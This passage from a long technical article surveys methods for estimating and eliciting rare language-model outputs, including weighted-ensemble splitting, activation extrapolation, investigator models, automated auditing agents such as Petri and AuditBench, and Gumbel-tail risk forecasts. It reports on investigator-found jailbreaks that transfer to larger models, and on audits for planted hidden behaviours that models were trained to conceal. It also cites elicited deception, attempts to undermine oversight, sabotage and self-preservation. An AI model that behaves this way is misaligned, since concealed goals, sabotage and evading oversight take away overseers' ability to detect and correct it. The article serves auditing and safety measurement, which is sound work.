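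The number of runs is also unclear. The percentages of Weighted Ensemble estimates that were zero are consistent with 34 runs but not with 40, because with 40 runs every percentage would be a multiple of 2.5.

The hybrid version has a clear practical advantage, since about 84% of plain samples of this size would contain no hits. But a run with many hits can still give a badly wrong estimate. More than three quarters of the hybrid version's final texts were toxic, with an effective sample size of about 750, which would normally suggest a relative error of about 4%. The actual spread was about 40 times larger because many hits were copies with the same opening. An auditor should therefore judge Weighted Ensemble's accuracy by comparing independent runs, not by the effective sample size of a single run.

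### Reusing the samples for a wider definition

Weighted Ensemble also lets the auditor widen the definition of a hit after sampling. All its text comes from the original model, so the same weighted texts give an estimate that is correct on average for any other mode. Liu and colleagues tested this with a different story prompt by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3.

| Method | Error at the original threshold | Error at the lowest threshold |
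|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, hybrid bins | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| Twisted SMC | 7.5% | 60.9% |
| LMTailRisk | 3.2% | 58.1% |

They explain the difference by pointing out that the ideal proposal for the old definition never produces the newly added outputs. Real proposals usually produce some, but perhaps very few. If the added outputs make up a share $\rho$ of the wider mode and the old proposal produces them with probability $\eta$, the relative error from $n$ samples is at least

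$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\rho^2}{\eta}-1\right)}$$

For the auditor in the previous section who reused 500 newt-heavy stories to count otters too, $\rho$ is 90% and $\eta$ is 0.072%, so the relative error is at least 150%.

Weighted Ensemble can also lose accuracy when the definition changes, because it thins out the bins that looked unpromising. In the marsh example, only 500 of the 990 other stories remain. If the new definition covers something found only in those other stories, the sample is about half as useful as a plain one. Lowering a threshold is a fairly easy test, since many slightly less toxic stories probably resemble the ones the method was already designed to find. A new kind of harm with different openings would be a harder test.

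### Harmful answers that are not very rare

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They ran each method only five times, with 1,024 answers per run. The main comparison uses plain sampling only to set the reference rate, from 10,000 answers, and does not test it with 1,024. At a rate of 2.59%, plain sampling with 1,024 answers would have a relative error of about 19%.

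The next table gives the results for three requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the expected relative error of an average over five plain samples of 1,024 answers.

| Type of request | Reference rate | Hits among Weighted Ensemble's answers | Error of its five-run average | Expected error of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.90% | 13.9% | 8.6% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.33% | 15.8% | 7.0% |
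| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.61% | 25.6% | 28% |

Plain sampling would probably have done better on the two more common kinds of answer. Weighted Ensemble barely increased the share of hits for disinformation and lowered it for hate and harassment. Its hits also had unequal weights, so for disinformation they were equivalent to about six equally weighted hits per run, whereas a plain sample would contain about 27. The method clearly produced more hits only for illegal goods, and its error there is about what plain sampling would give.

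Weighted Ensemble was more accurate than Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk on all three requests. This supports the claim that it is the best of these methods at a small budget, though five runs are few. It also needed less time because it has no proposal to train. But the results don't show that an auditor should prefer it to plain sampling, which already works well at rates of a few percent. A fair test of splitting on chatbots would need much rarer answers.

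The hybrid bins also require access to the model's activations. Without that access, an auditor can still use the score alone if the interface allows the model to continue a partial answer. Liu and colleagues suggest this for closed models, but it was less efficient than plain sampling in the toxic-story test.

### When chance lies in the prompt

Weighted Ensemble estimates how often one prompt produces a rare answer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the reverse problem described earlier, estimating what share of random prompts makes a particular target token the model's top choice. Splitting a text midway can't help there because the output is a single token.

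They used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. The prompts came from eight distributions, such as random English words, strings of hexadecimal characters, and fragments of Python code that end in a colon. Apart from fixed parts like the colon, each token was drawn independently of the others. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion ($2^{32}$) prompts from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method roughly 65,000 ($2^{16}$) model calls.

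Even the true rates are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured rate has a relative error of almost 50%.

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to the prompts:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) calculates how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score, and makes the helpful tokens more frequent. It treats the positions separately.
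- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) starts from a random prompt and replaces one token at a time, favouring prompts that give the target a high score. It can find combinations of tokens that matter only together, such as two identical tokens at the end.

The other two extrapolate from activations. They run the model on ordinary random prompts, record its internal numbers, and estimate how often those numbers would take values that produce the target:

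- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score. It treats these gaps as a bell curve and estimates from the curve's tail how often the target would win.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the activations just before the final scores and splits each one into a component along a chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, as if the two were independent, and counts the combinations that would produce the target.

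With 65,536 prompts, QLD gets about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the components avoids having to check each combination. In an idealised case where the component and the remainder contribute equally to the target's score, QLD can detect a rate of one in a billion with about 32,000 prompts. If one contributes twice as much as the other, it needs about 100,000. If only one of them matters, it needs a billion, the same as plain sampling.

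### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Ordinary squared error is a poor way to compare such methods. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only $10^{-12}$, although it misses the risk entirely. Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true rate $P$ and the estimate $\hat P$:

$$L=\frac{P}{\hat P}-\ln\frac{P}{\hat P}-1$$

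A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. For a true rate of one in a million, an estimate of one in ten million has a loss of $10-2.30-1=6.70$. An estimate of one in 100,000 has a loss of $0.1+2.30-1=1.40$. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, but the loss for the underestimate is almost five times as large.

The table shows average losses over the eight distributions. The first results column gives the loss from using the best single guess for every token in a distribution. This stands in for plain sampling, because 65,000 prompts would usually contain no hits.

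| Model | Single guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| Two layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| Four layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, with ITGIS ahead on the smallest model and MHIS on the other two, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. GLD was hardly better than the single guess. None of the methods was precise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to estimates that are always about 11 times too high, or always about 3.8 times too low. Results also varied with the prompts, and MHIS's loss on the four-layer model ranged from 0.55 to 2.30.

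These losses also make the methods look somewhat more accurate than they would be in a real audit. An estimate of zero has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of the other tokens. An auditor who doesn't know any true rates can't fit that formula.

The budgets were not quite equal either. MHIS used 50% more calls to start its search, and both importance-sampling methods need a new search for every target. QLD can reuse the same activations for all targets, which is an advantage if the auditor has many outputs to check.

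### Estimating a rate without an example

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation even though importance sampling performed better. Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds a prompt that produces the target, which is sometimes infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a particular string, so importance sampling would return zero. But the outputs behave as if they were random, so we can easily estimate the probability of any one string as about 1 in $2^{256}$.

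A model that behaves well in tests but badly in real use would pose a similar problem, because the prompts that trigger the bad behaviour might be very hard to find. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of prompts broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model might receive in use, then estimating the rate of catastrophic behaviour over that distribution.

They also see a use in training, where developers could adjust a model to lower the estimated rate of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding prompts that produce the output and training on them, which developers already do. Extrapolation might reduce the rate of failures that nobody has been able to trigger.

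This does not yet work well. QLD improved when given far more than the standard 65,536 prompts, but it levelled off and still performed worse than importance sampling. The remaining error comes from treating the component and the remainder as independent when they are not. QLD also only recombines activations that ordinary prompts produce. If a hidden trigger caused activations unlike any of those, the recombined ones would probably not include them, and the auditor would have no example to reveal the mistake.

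The experiments are also very different from the cases that worry auditors most. A developer who feared one particular token could block it, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge. Harmful plans or faulty programs are much longer than one token, and real prompts don't consist of independently drawn tokens.

### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* combines splitting with extrapolation. Its method, GA-AMLS, splits activations instead of texts, again just before the final scores:

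1. Record the activations for ordinary random prompts, and fit a probability distribution to them.
2. Draw many artificial activations from the fitted distribution. Score each by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its best rival.
3. Set a threshold that some of the activations pass, record the share that pass, drop the rest and copy the survivors.
4. Move the copies by small random steps, so that they differ from each other but stay plausible under the fitted distribution. Reject any step that falls below the threshold.
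5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins, then multiply the recorded shares.

Activations are lists of numbers, so they can change gradually, whereas a prompt can only change by whole tokens. The search therefore rarely gets stuck at zero. But it can end at activations that no real prompt produces, so the result is only as accurate as the fitted distribution. The paper uses a distribution that allows for more extreme values than a bell curve. In tuning, bell curves typically gave about five times its loss. The chosen distribution still treats the dimensions of the activations as independent, and the paper attributes some severe underestimates, especially for hexadecimal prompts, to a poor fit in the tails.

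The paper tests GA-AMLS on the same models and prompt distributions that Wu and Hilton used. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

### Whether underestimates cost more

Which method comes out ahead depends on the cost of each kind of error. The paper uses an adjustable loss that penalises underestimates more heavily as a parameter $\alpha$ rises. In its basic form, with the true rate $P$ and a rescaling that makes equal relative errors comparable, the loss is

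$$L_\alpha=P^{\,\alpha-2}\int_{P}^{\hat P}(t-P)\,t^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

| Setting | Loss for an estimate ten times too low | Loss for an estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ (half the squared relative error) | 0.405 | 40.5 |
| $\alpha=1.5$ | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| $\alpha=2$ (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 |

The full version replaces $t^{-\alpha}$ with $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a very small number. This keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so the estimates don't first need adjusting with known true rates.

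At $\alpha=1.5$, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With the same estimates scored at $\alpha=2$, which penalizes underestimates more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate.

The paper concludes that an auditor looking for catastrophic failures may prefer QLD, while one who needs to limit false alarms may prefer GA-AMLS. The advice about QLD is risky. QLD overestimated on these small models because its independence assumption failed in a particular way, and it may underestimate on another model. An auditor who wants to err on the high side could instead multiply the less biased estimate by a stated safety factor, which readers of the audit can see and dispute.

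## Searching for a rare output on purpose

The methods so far fix the prompt or draw it from a stated distribution, because a rate is only defined relative to one of these. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether a model can produce some output can instead search for prompts that elicit it. This can find outputs that plain sampling would almost never produce.

### Existence and frequency

One newt story from an unaltered model is enough to establish that the model can write them with the prompt, system prompt and sampling settings used, provided the detector classified the story correctly. If only an altered model wrote the story, the auditor still has to check the original model, by sampling from it or by calculating whether its probability of writing the same text is more than negligible.

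The share of searches that succeed depends on how hard the auditor looks. If each prompt has a 2% chance of eliciting the output, 18% of searches succeed within ten prompts and 87% within 100, even though the model is the same. Neither figure measures how often anyone would come across the output.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) present their findings as case studies, including models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Case studies suit this evidence because presenting one means claiming only that something happened.

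### A lower bound from found texts

An auditor with access to token probabilities can recover part of a rate. For a fixed prompt $c$, the probabilities of any distinct texts $x_1,\dots,x_k$ in mode $A$ are parts of the sum that defines the mode's probability, so

$$P(A\mid c)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}p(x_i\mid c)$$

The auditor can find the texts by any method, such as a prompt that asks for newts by name, as long as the auditor then calculates their probabilities under the original prompt and settings. Each text counts once, however many times the search produced it.

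The bound is useless for whole stories. Each has a probability of about 4 in $10^{20}$, as calculated earlier for a 200-token reply, so a million of them would give a lower bound of only 4 in $10^{14}$. Openings work much better. Suppose a search finds three openings that make a newt the main animal in the toy model's story, with probabilities of 20, 9 and 4 in a million. If none of them is the beginning of another, they add up to 33 in a million, a third of the true rate of 1 in 10,000. If only nine in ten continuations keep the newt as the main animal, the auditor multiplies the total by 0.9, and has to estimate that share by sampling continuations.

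Further searching can only raise this lower bound. It can't give an upper bound, because the auditor doesn't know the total probability of the newt stories that nobody has found.

### Sampling again at the found prompt

When the search varies the prompt, the auditor needs new samples from any prompt that produced the output. Suppose a search tries 10,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a newt. About ten will produce one, though they are no more likely to do so again than the other 9,990. A hundred new draws from each of the ten would produce about one more newt in total. A prompt that produces newts 40% of the time would produce about 40 in a hundred draws.

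The auditor then varies the prompt in ordinary ways. If a request for a bedtime story set by a garden pond in spring produces newts in 40 of 100 draws, the auditor can reword it, translate it, and remove the season and then the pond. If newts disappear only when the pond is removed, the trigger is broad and many users might encounter it, but if moving one comma is enough to make them disappear, probably few users will.

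In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user request that lead a model to act against its developer's description of its character, rather than for single prompts that no real user would send. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues start from a scenario and measure how 12 features of it change a model's behaviour. They also guard against circular analysis, which is using the same data to choose an effect and to measure it.

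The largest published example of searching and then resampling is *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce. It catalogues over 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open models, with more than 175,000 transcripts. Some of the searches used access to the model's internals to change prompts gradually, and others generated and tested prompts in bulk. The researchers then grouped similar prompts into patterns and drew many new responses to estimate each pattern's rate. In one pattern, a model replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma.

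The rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. They apply to the prompts in the catalogue and don't measure how often people send such prompts. The search probably also missed patterns with rates well below 1%, since a pattern with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would seldom have produced a transcript to collect.

Detector errors also matter more in searching than in sampling, because a prompt that triggers a false positive scores as well as one that produces the rare output. An early self-harm judge used by Chowdhury and colleagues counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people label the search results and revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the human ones.

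### Investigator models

Writing prompts by hand is slow, so some researchers train a second model to do it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train an investigator that receives a wanted response $y$ and writes a prompt $x$ intended to produce it. With $p$ for the target model and $\pi$ for the investigator, the training maximises the average of

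$$\log p(y\mid x)\;-\;\beta_1\log\pi(x\mid y)\;+\;\beta_2\log p(x)$$

The first term rewards prompts that make the response probable. The other two reward variety and natural wording, with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The training has three stages:

1. Collect ordinary prompts and the target's responses, then train the investigator to guess the prompt from the response.
2. Have the investigator propose several prompts for each wanted response, and train it to prefer those that make the response more probable.
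3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty on prompts that earlier rounds would already have written.

The third stage deals with a shortcut. After one round, the investigator often just prompted the target to repeat the desired text. This proves that the output is possible, but it doesn't help an auditor.

In the main test of the method, which targeted Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage used a million pairs and the later stages used 25,000 wanted responses. This requires a lot of training at the start, but the trained investigator can then handle a new target behaviour without further training.

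One experiment tried to elicit 3,600 false answers to questions about common misconceptions, such as the belief that bulls attack capes because the capes are red. For 85% of these answers, at least one of 25 prompts got the model to support the false answer. The paper's abstract calls this an "85% hallucination rate", which could be misread as the success rate of a single prompt. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 7% would produce 85% after 25 attempts. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds raised the figure to 93%. If the chances were equal, it would have passed 99%, so some false answers must be much harder to elicit than others.

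Some of the successes are also debatable. In one, the writer of the prompt claimed to be turning into a vampire, and the model went along with the story. The judge, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, counted the response as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, but a human reader might call it fiction.

Li and colleagues also found prompts that got harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B for all 50 requests in a standard test, though they warn that the automatic grader produces some false positives. The same prompts worked for 49 of the 50 requests on a much larger Llama model, but for at most 14 on GPT-4o and 13 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An auditor can therefore use an open model to find candidate prompts for a closed one, but has to test each on the closed model.

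### A propensity bound as a guide

Early in a search for a very rare output, every prompt fails, so the investigator has nothing to learn from. In 2025 Transluce proposed the propensity bound (PRBO) to solve this problem. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce* describes it as a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language.

According to *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which reuses the method, the responses come from a proposal distribution $q$ that shows the behaviour more readily than the target does. Each response earns a score for the behaviour, plus a correction for how likely the target is to write it compared with the proposal. For a yes-or-no mode and a proposal that produces only hits, the bound takes a simple form:

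$$\log P(A\mid c)\ \ge\ E_{y\sim q}\big[\log p(y\mid c)-\log q(y\mid c)\big]$$

The average of the importance weights $p/q$ is at most the mode's probability, and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average.

In the earlier example, half the toy model's newt stories call the animal an eft. If a proposal produces "newt" 90% of the time and "eft" 10% of the time, the bound is 0.0069%, against a true rate of 0.01%. If the proposal never produces "eft", the bound is 0.005%, which is half the true rate but still a valid lower bound. Importance sampling with that proposal would give the same 0.005% as an estimate of the rate, with a small reported error.

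The bound can guide a search because it rises long before any hit appears in ordinary samples. If a new prompt makes the same harmful response a thousand times more probable, from one in a billion to one in a million, the bound goes up by 6.9. Ordinary sampling would produce no hits in either case. Because the search picks the prompt with the highest bound, the auditor should recalculate that bound with new samples before reporting it.

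Transluce used the bound to train investigators on versions of Llama, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found cases in which models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The method requires the target's token probabilities, a suitable proposal distribution, and compute to train the investigator.

### Automated auditing agents

Many failures occur only in long conversations or when the model uses tools, so a search for single prompts will miss them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open tool for such cases. A person writes a short description of a situation, an auditor model plays it out with the target over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. The tool explores many situations instead of optimising one prompt. In tests of 14 models with 111 descriptions, it elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's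 *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic, so that targets are less likely to recognise them as tests. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A run takes fairly little compute compared with training an investigator. One published setup used 106 descriptions, with three conversations for each and up to 15 turns per conversation, which produced about 318 transcripts per model. It kept the 50 that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Those 50 are useful for an auditor to read, but they are a biased sample of the 318, which were not sampled from real use.

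Bloom, a companion tool from Anthropic, starts from one named behaviour and generates scenarios to measure it. Its makers tested four behaviours, including self-preservation and delusional sycophancy, on 16 models, and report that the work took only a few days. Bloom's "elicitation rate" is the share of generated conversations that a judge scores at least 7 out of 10. Because it is a proportion, it can be used to compare models on the same scenarios. It differs from the elicitation probability, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines for a single query, and it does not measure how often users' queries produce the behaviour.

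### Guiding image models towards unusual pictures

Minority guidance, which Um, Lee and Ye introduced in 2023, is a search of this kind for diffusion models. If a picture is partly covered with noise and the model reconstructs it in one step, the result drifts towards common features. An ordinary face comes back nearly unchanged, while an unusual hat or pose tends to disappear. The difference between the picture and its reconstruction therefore measures how unusual the picture is for the model.

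In the original method, a separate network learns to predict this difference from noisy pictures, and its predictions push each generation step towards unusual results. The researchers reported that this produced more low-density pictures than ordinary sampling for subjects such as faces and bedrooms. The method requires a pass through the training pictures and training the extra network, but a later version by Um and Ye avoids both steps.

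Minority guidance doesn't require the auditor to name a mode, so it can suggest ones the auditor hadn't thought of. But it favors anything unusual, so a prompt for nurses may produce many images with strange lighting or odd camera angles before it produces a man. Guidance also alters the model, so a guided picture of a male nurse doesn't show that users will ever get one. If each step adds fresh noise, importance weights could in principle correct for the guidance, but over hundreds of steps they would probably become too uneven to use. It is simpler to count the men in a sample from the unguided model.

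### What an empty search is worth

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same search finds a behaviour that is present. Researchers measure this by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know what it is can identify it. In an early test by Anthropic, three of the four teams investigating the same model found its hidden objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the task to AI agents, which can repeat it as often as necessary.

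Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, using four training methods for each, and trained the resulting 56 models not to admit the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

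| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up varied conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| A version of the target steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, and the scoring is lenient because it does not penalise nine wrong guesses. The training method mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

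Which behaviours the agent missed depended on where it looked:

| Planted behaviour | Often missed with | Usually or more often found with |
|---|---|---|
| Scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up | Ordinary chat (found in 1 of 16 runs) | Varied texts to continue (15 of 16) |
| Only praise for Anthropic's researchers, normal feedback for others | Ordinary chat and all tools that use the target's internals | User messages written by the target (15 and 14 of 16 on two models) |
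| Agreement with users who are wrong | Ordinary chat (17 of 64) | Petri summaries (41 of 64) |
| Withholding information that could harm animals | Petri summaries (37 of 64) | Ordinary chat (60 of 64) |

In an earlier account, Sheshadri and colleagues also say that ordinary chat often fails to bring out a secret preference for Russia's interests, or coded messages that appear only when the model thinks it is writing training data. Some misses occurred because the auditor failed to recognise an output that had appeared. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more excitable as conversations went on, but the agents mistook this for flattery.

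An auditor can use these success rates to judge a search that finds nothing. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If the search finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 9.5%. With a success rate of 22%, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 16%.

Repeating the search may not help much. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would all fail only 11% of the time. But if the search always finds some behaviours and never finds others, five failures provide no more evidence than one. The results above fall between these two cases, which is a good reason to use a different method for the next run.

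A small test can also look more reassuring than it is. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With only three saboteurs tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide, as the title indicates.

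### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse. But they also trained their models to conceal the behaviour, and many natural faults are not concealed. The success rates could therefore overstate or understate how often the same methods would find a natural fault.

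A larger problem for rare outputs is that most of the behaviours in AuditBench are hidden behind a condition and appear readily once the agent meets it. A search that is good at finding the condition might still be very bad at finding an output that occurs once in 100,000 responses, whatever the prompt. To test whether a search can find such outputs, researchers would have to plant behaviours at known low rates and check those rates by plain sampling before the search begins.

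AuditBench also contained one fault that nobody had planted. A mistake in the training data taught some of the models to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message. A later scan of 11,060 transcripts found this in about 20% of them, and the researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The scan also flagged other unplanned behaviours, but these came up in under 1% of about 17,000 repeated responses, and the paper suggests that they may be sampling accidents rather than real side effects. That distinction doesn't help an auditor of rare outputs, because users would constantly see a behaviour that occurs once in 500 responses, even though each occurrence is a sampling accident.

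### The overlap between two searches

Two searches of the same model allow a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 behaviours and the other finds 15, with 6 in common. The second search found 6 of the first one's 20, or 30%. If the searches are independent and all behaviours are equally easy to find, it should also have found about 30% of all the behaviours there are, so its 15 suggest a total of

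$$\frac{20\times15}{6}=50$$

Together the searches found 29 different behaviours, which leaves about 21 not yet found. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. The method suits searches that stop at the first example of a behaviour because, unlike the single-sample estimates of unseen modes, it doesn't need a count of how often each behaviour appeared.

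The estimate is rough because the two lists share only six behaviours, which gives a standard error of about ten. It also depends on how the auditor matches the lists. If two of the six pairs are different behaviours with similar descriptions, the estimate rises to 75.

Shared blind spots are more serious, and they make the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 100 behaviours. Half are easy to find, and the two searches independently find 40% and 30% of those. The other half appear only in long conversations, which neither search tries. The searches are again expected to find 20 and 15 behaviours, with 6 in common, so the estimate is again 50. Smaller differences in difficulty also lower the estimate, because behaviours that are easy for one search to find are usually easy for the other, which inflates the overlap.

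If two searches have opposite strengths, their results overlap less and the estimated total is too high. This could happen with Petri summaries and ordinary chat, which each did well on behaviours where the other did poorly. But when both searches use English prompts, single questions and the same judge, shared blind spots are the more likely problem, so the auditor can treat 50 as a rough minimum and make the next search as different as possible from the first two.

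## Projecting from an evaluation to use at scale

An evaluation covers the prompts an auditor has tried, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about the millions that nobody has tried. Multiplying the output's average rate by the expected traffic gives a sensible estimate only if the evaluation includes the prompts that account for most of the risk.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful answer half the time, and every other prompt does so one time in a million. The average rate is 5.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the risky prompts. About 90% of evaluations with 1,000 prompts would contain no risky prompts. The auditor would then report a rate of one in a million, about 51 times too low, even after measuring the rate for every tested prompt perfectly.

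### Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

Jones and colleagues describe the risk over $n$ prompts with three quantities, all based on $p_i$, the elicitation probability of prompt $i$.

- Worst-query risk is the highest $p_i$ among the $n$ prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose $p_i$ exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one hit when the model answers each prompt once, or $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$.

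The table applies them to 100,000 prompts in two cases. In one, exactly ten prompts are risky, as in the example above. In the other, every prompt has the same rate, equal to the average in the first case.

| | Ten risky prompts | Equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50% | 0.005% |
| Behaviour frequency above 10% | 1 in 10,000 | zero |
| Aggregate risk | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Someone who finds one of the ten risky prompts can get the harmful answer almost at will, which is impossible in the other case. This difference barely affects aggregate risk. If prompts arrive independently, the aggregate risk averaged over all possible sets of $n$ prompts depends only on the average rate. Aggregate risk is still hard to forecast, because the average rate depends on prompts that the evaluation has probably missed.

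### The Gumbel-tail forecast

Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts gives a fair estimate of $Q_p(100)$ and a rough one of $Q_p(1{,}000)$, but anything beyond that requires extrapolation. Jones and colleagues extrapolate on a transformed scale, with natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

This score rises with $p$ and has no upper limit. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest of many independent values tends to follow one of three families of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which has a location $\mu$ and a scale $\beta$. The share of prompts with a score above a high value $\psi$ is then

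$$S(\psi)=1-\exp\!\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right)\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

because $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$ is close to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, with $a=-1/\beta$ and $b=\mu/\beta$. At the score that one prompt in $n$ reaches, $S$ equals $1/n$, so

$$-\log n=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

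The paper prints $\log n-b$ in the last step, which doesn't follow from the line before it. With the sign corrected, converting back to probabilities gives

$$-\log Q_p(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, the logarithm of $-\log Q_p(n)$ falls linearly with $\log n$. To make a forecast, the auditor fits $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extends the line.

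The case for the Gumbel family rests partly on an analogy. A language model's error falls as a power of the computation used to train it, and Jones and colleagues suggest that drawing more prompts resembles a search with more computation. The formula makes the worst prompt's probability approach 100% as $n$ grows. If no prompt that users send could have a probability above 1%, the forecast would eventually be too high.

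### A worked forecast

Suppose the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the top prompt in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

| Top prompt in | $-\log p$ | $p$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 0.017 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by two thirds. The line has $a\approx-5.68$ and $b\approx-19.52$. With the printed sign, the formula gives a probability of 98.6% for the top prompt in 100. The auditor has just measured that probability as one in a million, so they would be unlikely to miss the mistake when using the formula.

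The same line can be read in reverse to give the behaviour frequency, which is the fraction of prompts whose probability exceeds a given threshold. About one prompt in 51,000 should have a probability above 1%, and about one in 2.4 billion should exceed 50%. To estimate aggregate risk, the auditor simulates $n$ prompts by drawing a random percentile for each one, then uses the measured probability if the evaluation covers that percentile and the forecast if it doesn't.

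Small measurement errors grow quickly as the line is extended. If the top prompt in 1,000 had a probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast for the top prompt in 100,000 would fall from 0.017 to 0.0027. Prompts with a probability above 50% would be about 1,600 times rarer, at one in 3.9 trillion. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this effect, but all ten come from one evaluation, and a single unusual prompt at the top can still change the line's slope.

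False flags can make the forecast too low. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 answers to each prompt. The two measured probabilities rise to about 1 and 2 in 10,000, so the line becomes much flatter. The forecast for the top prompt in 100,000 drops to 0.0007, about 1/25 of what it would be without false flags.

### Tests with up to 90,000 prompts

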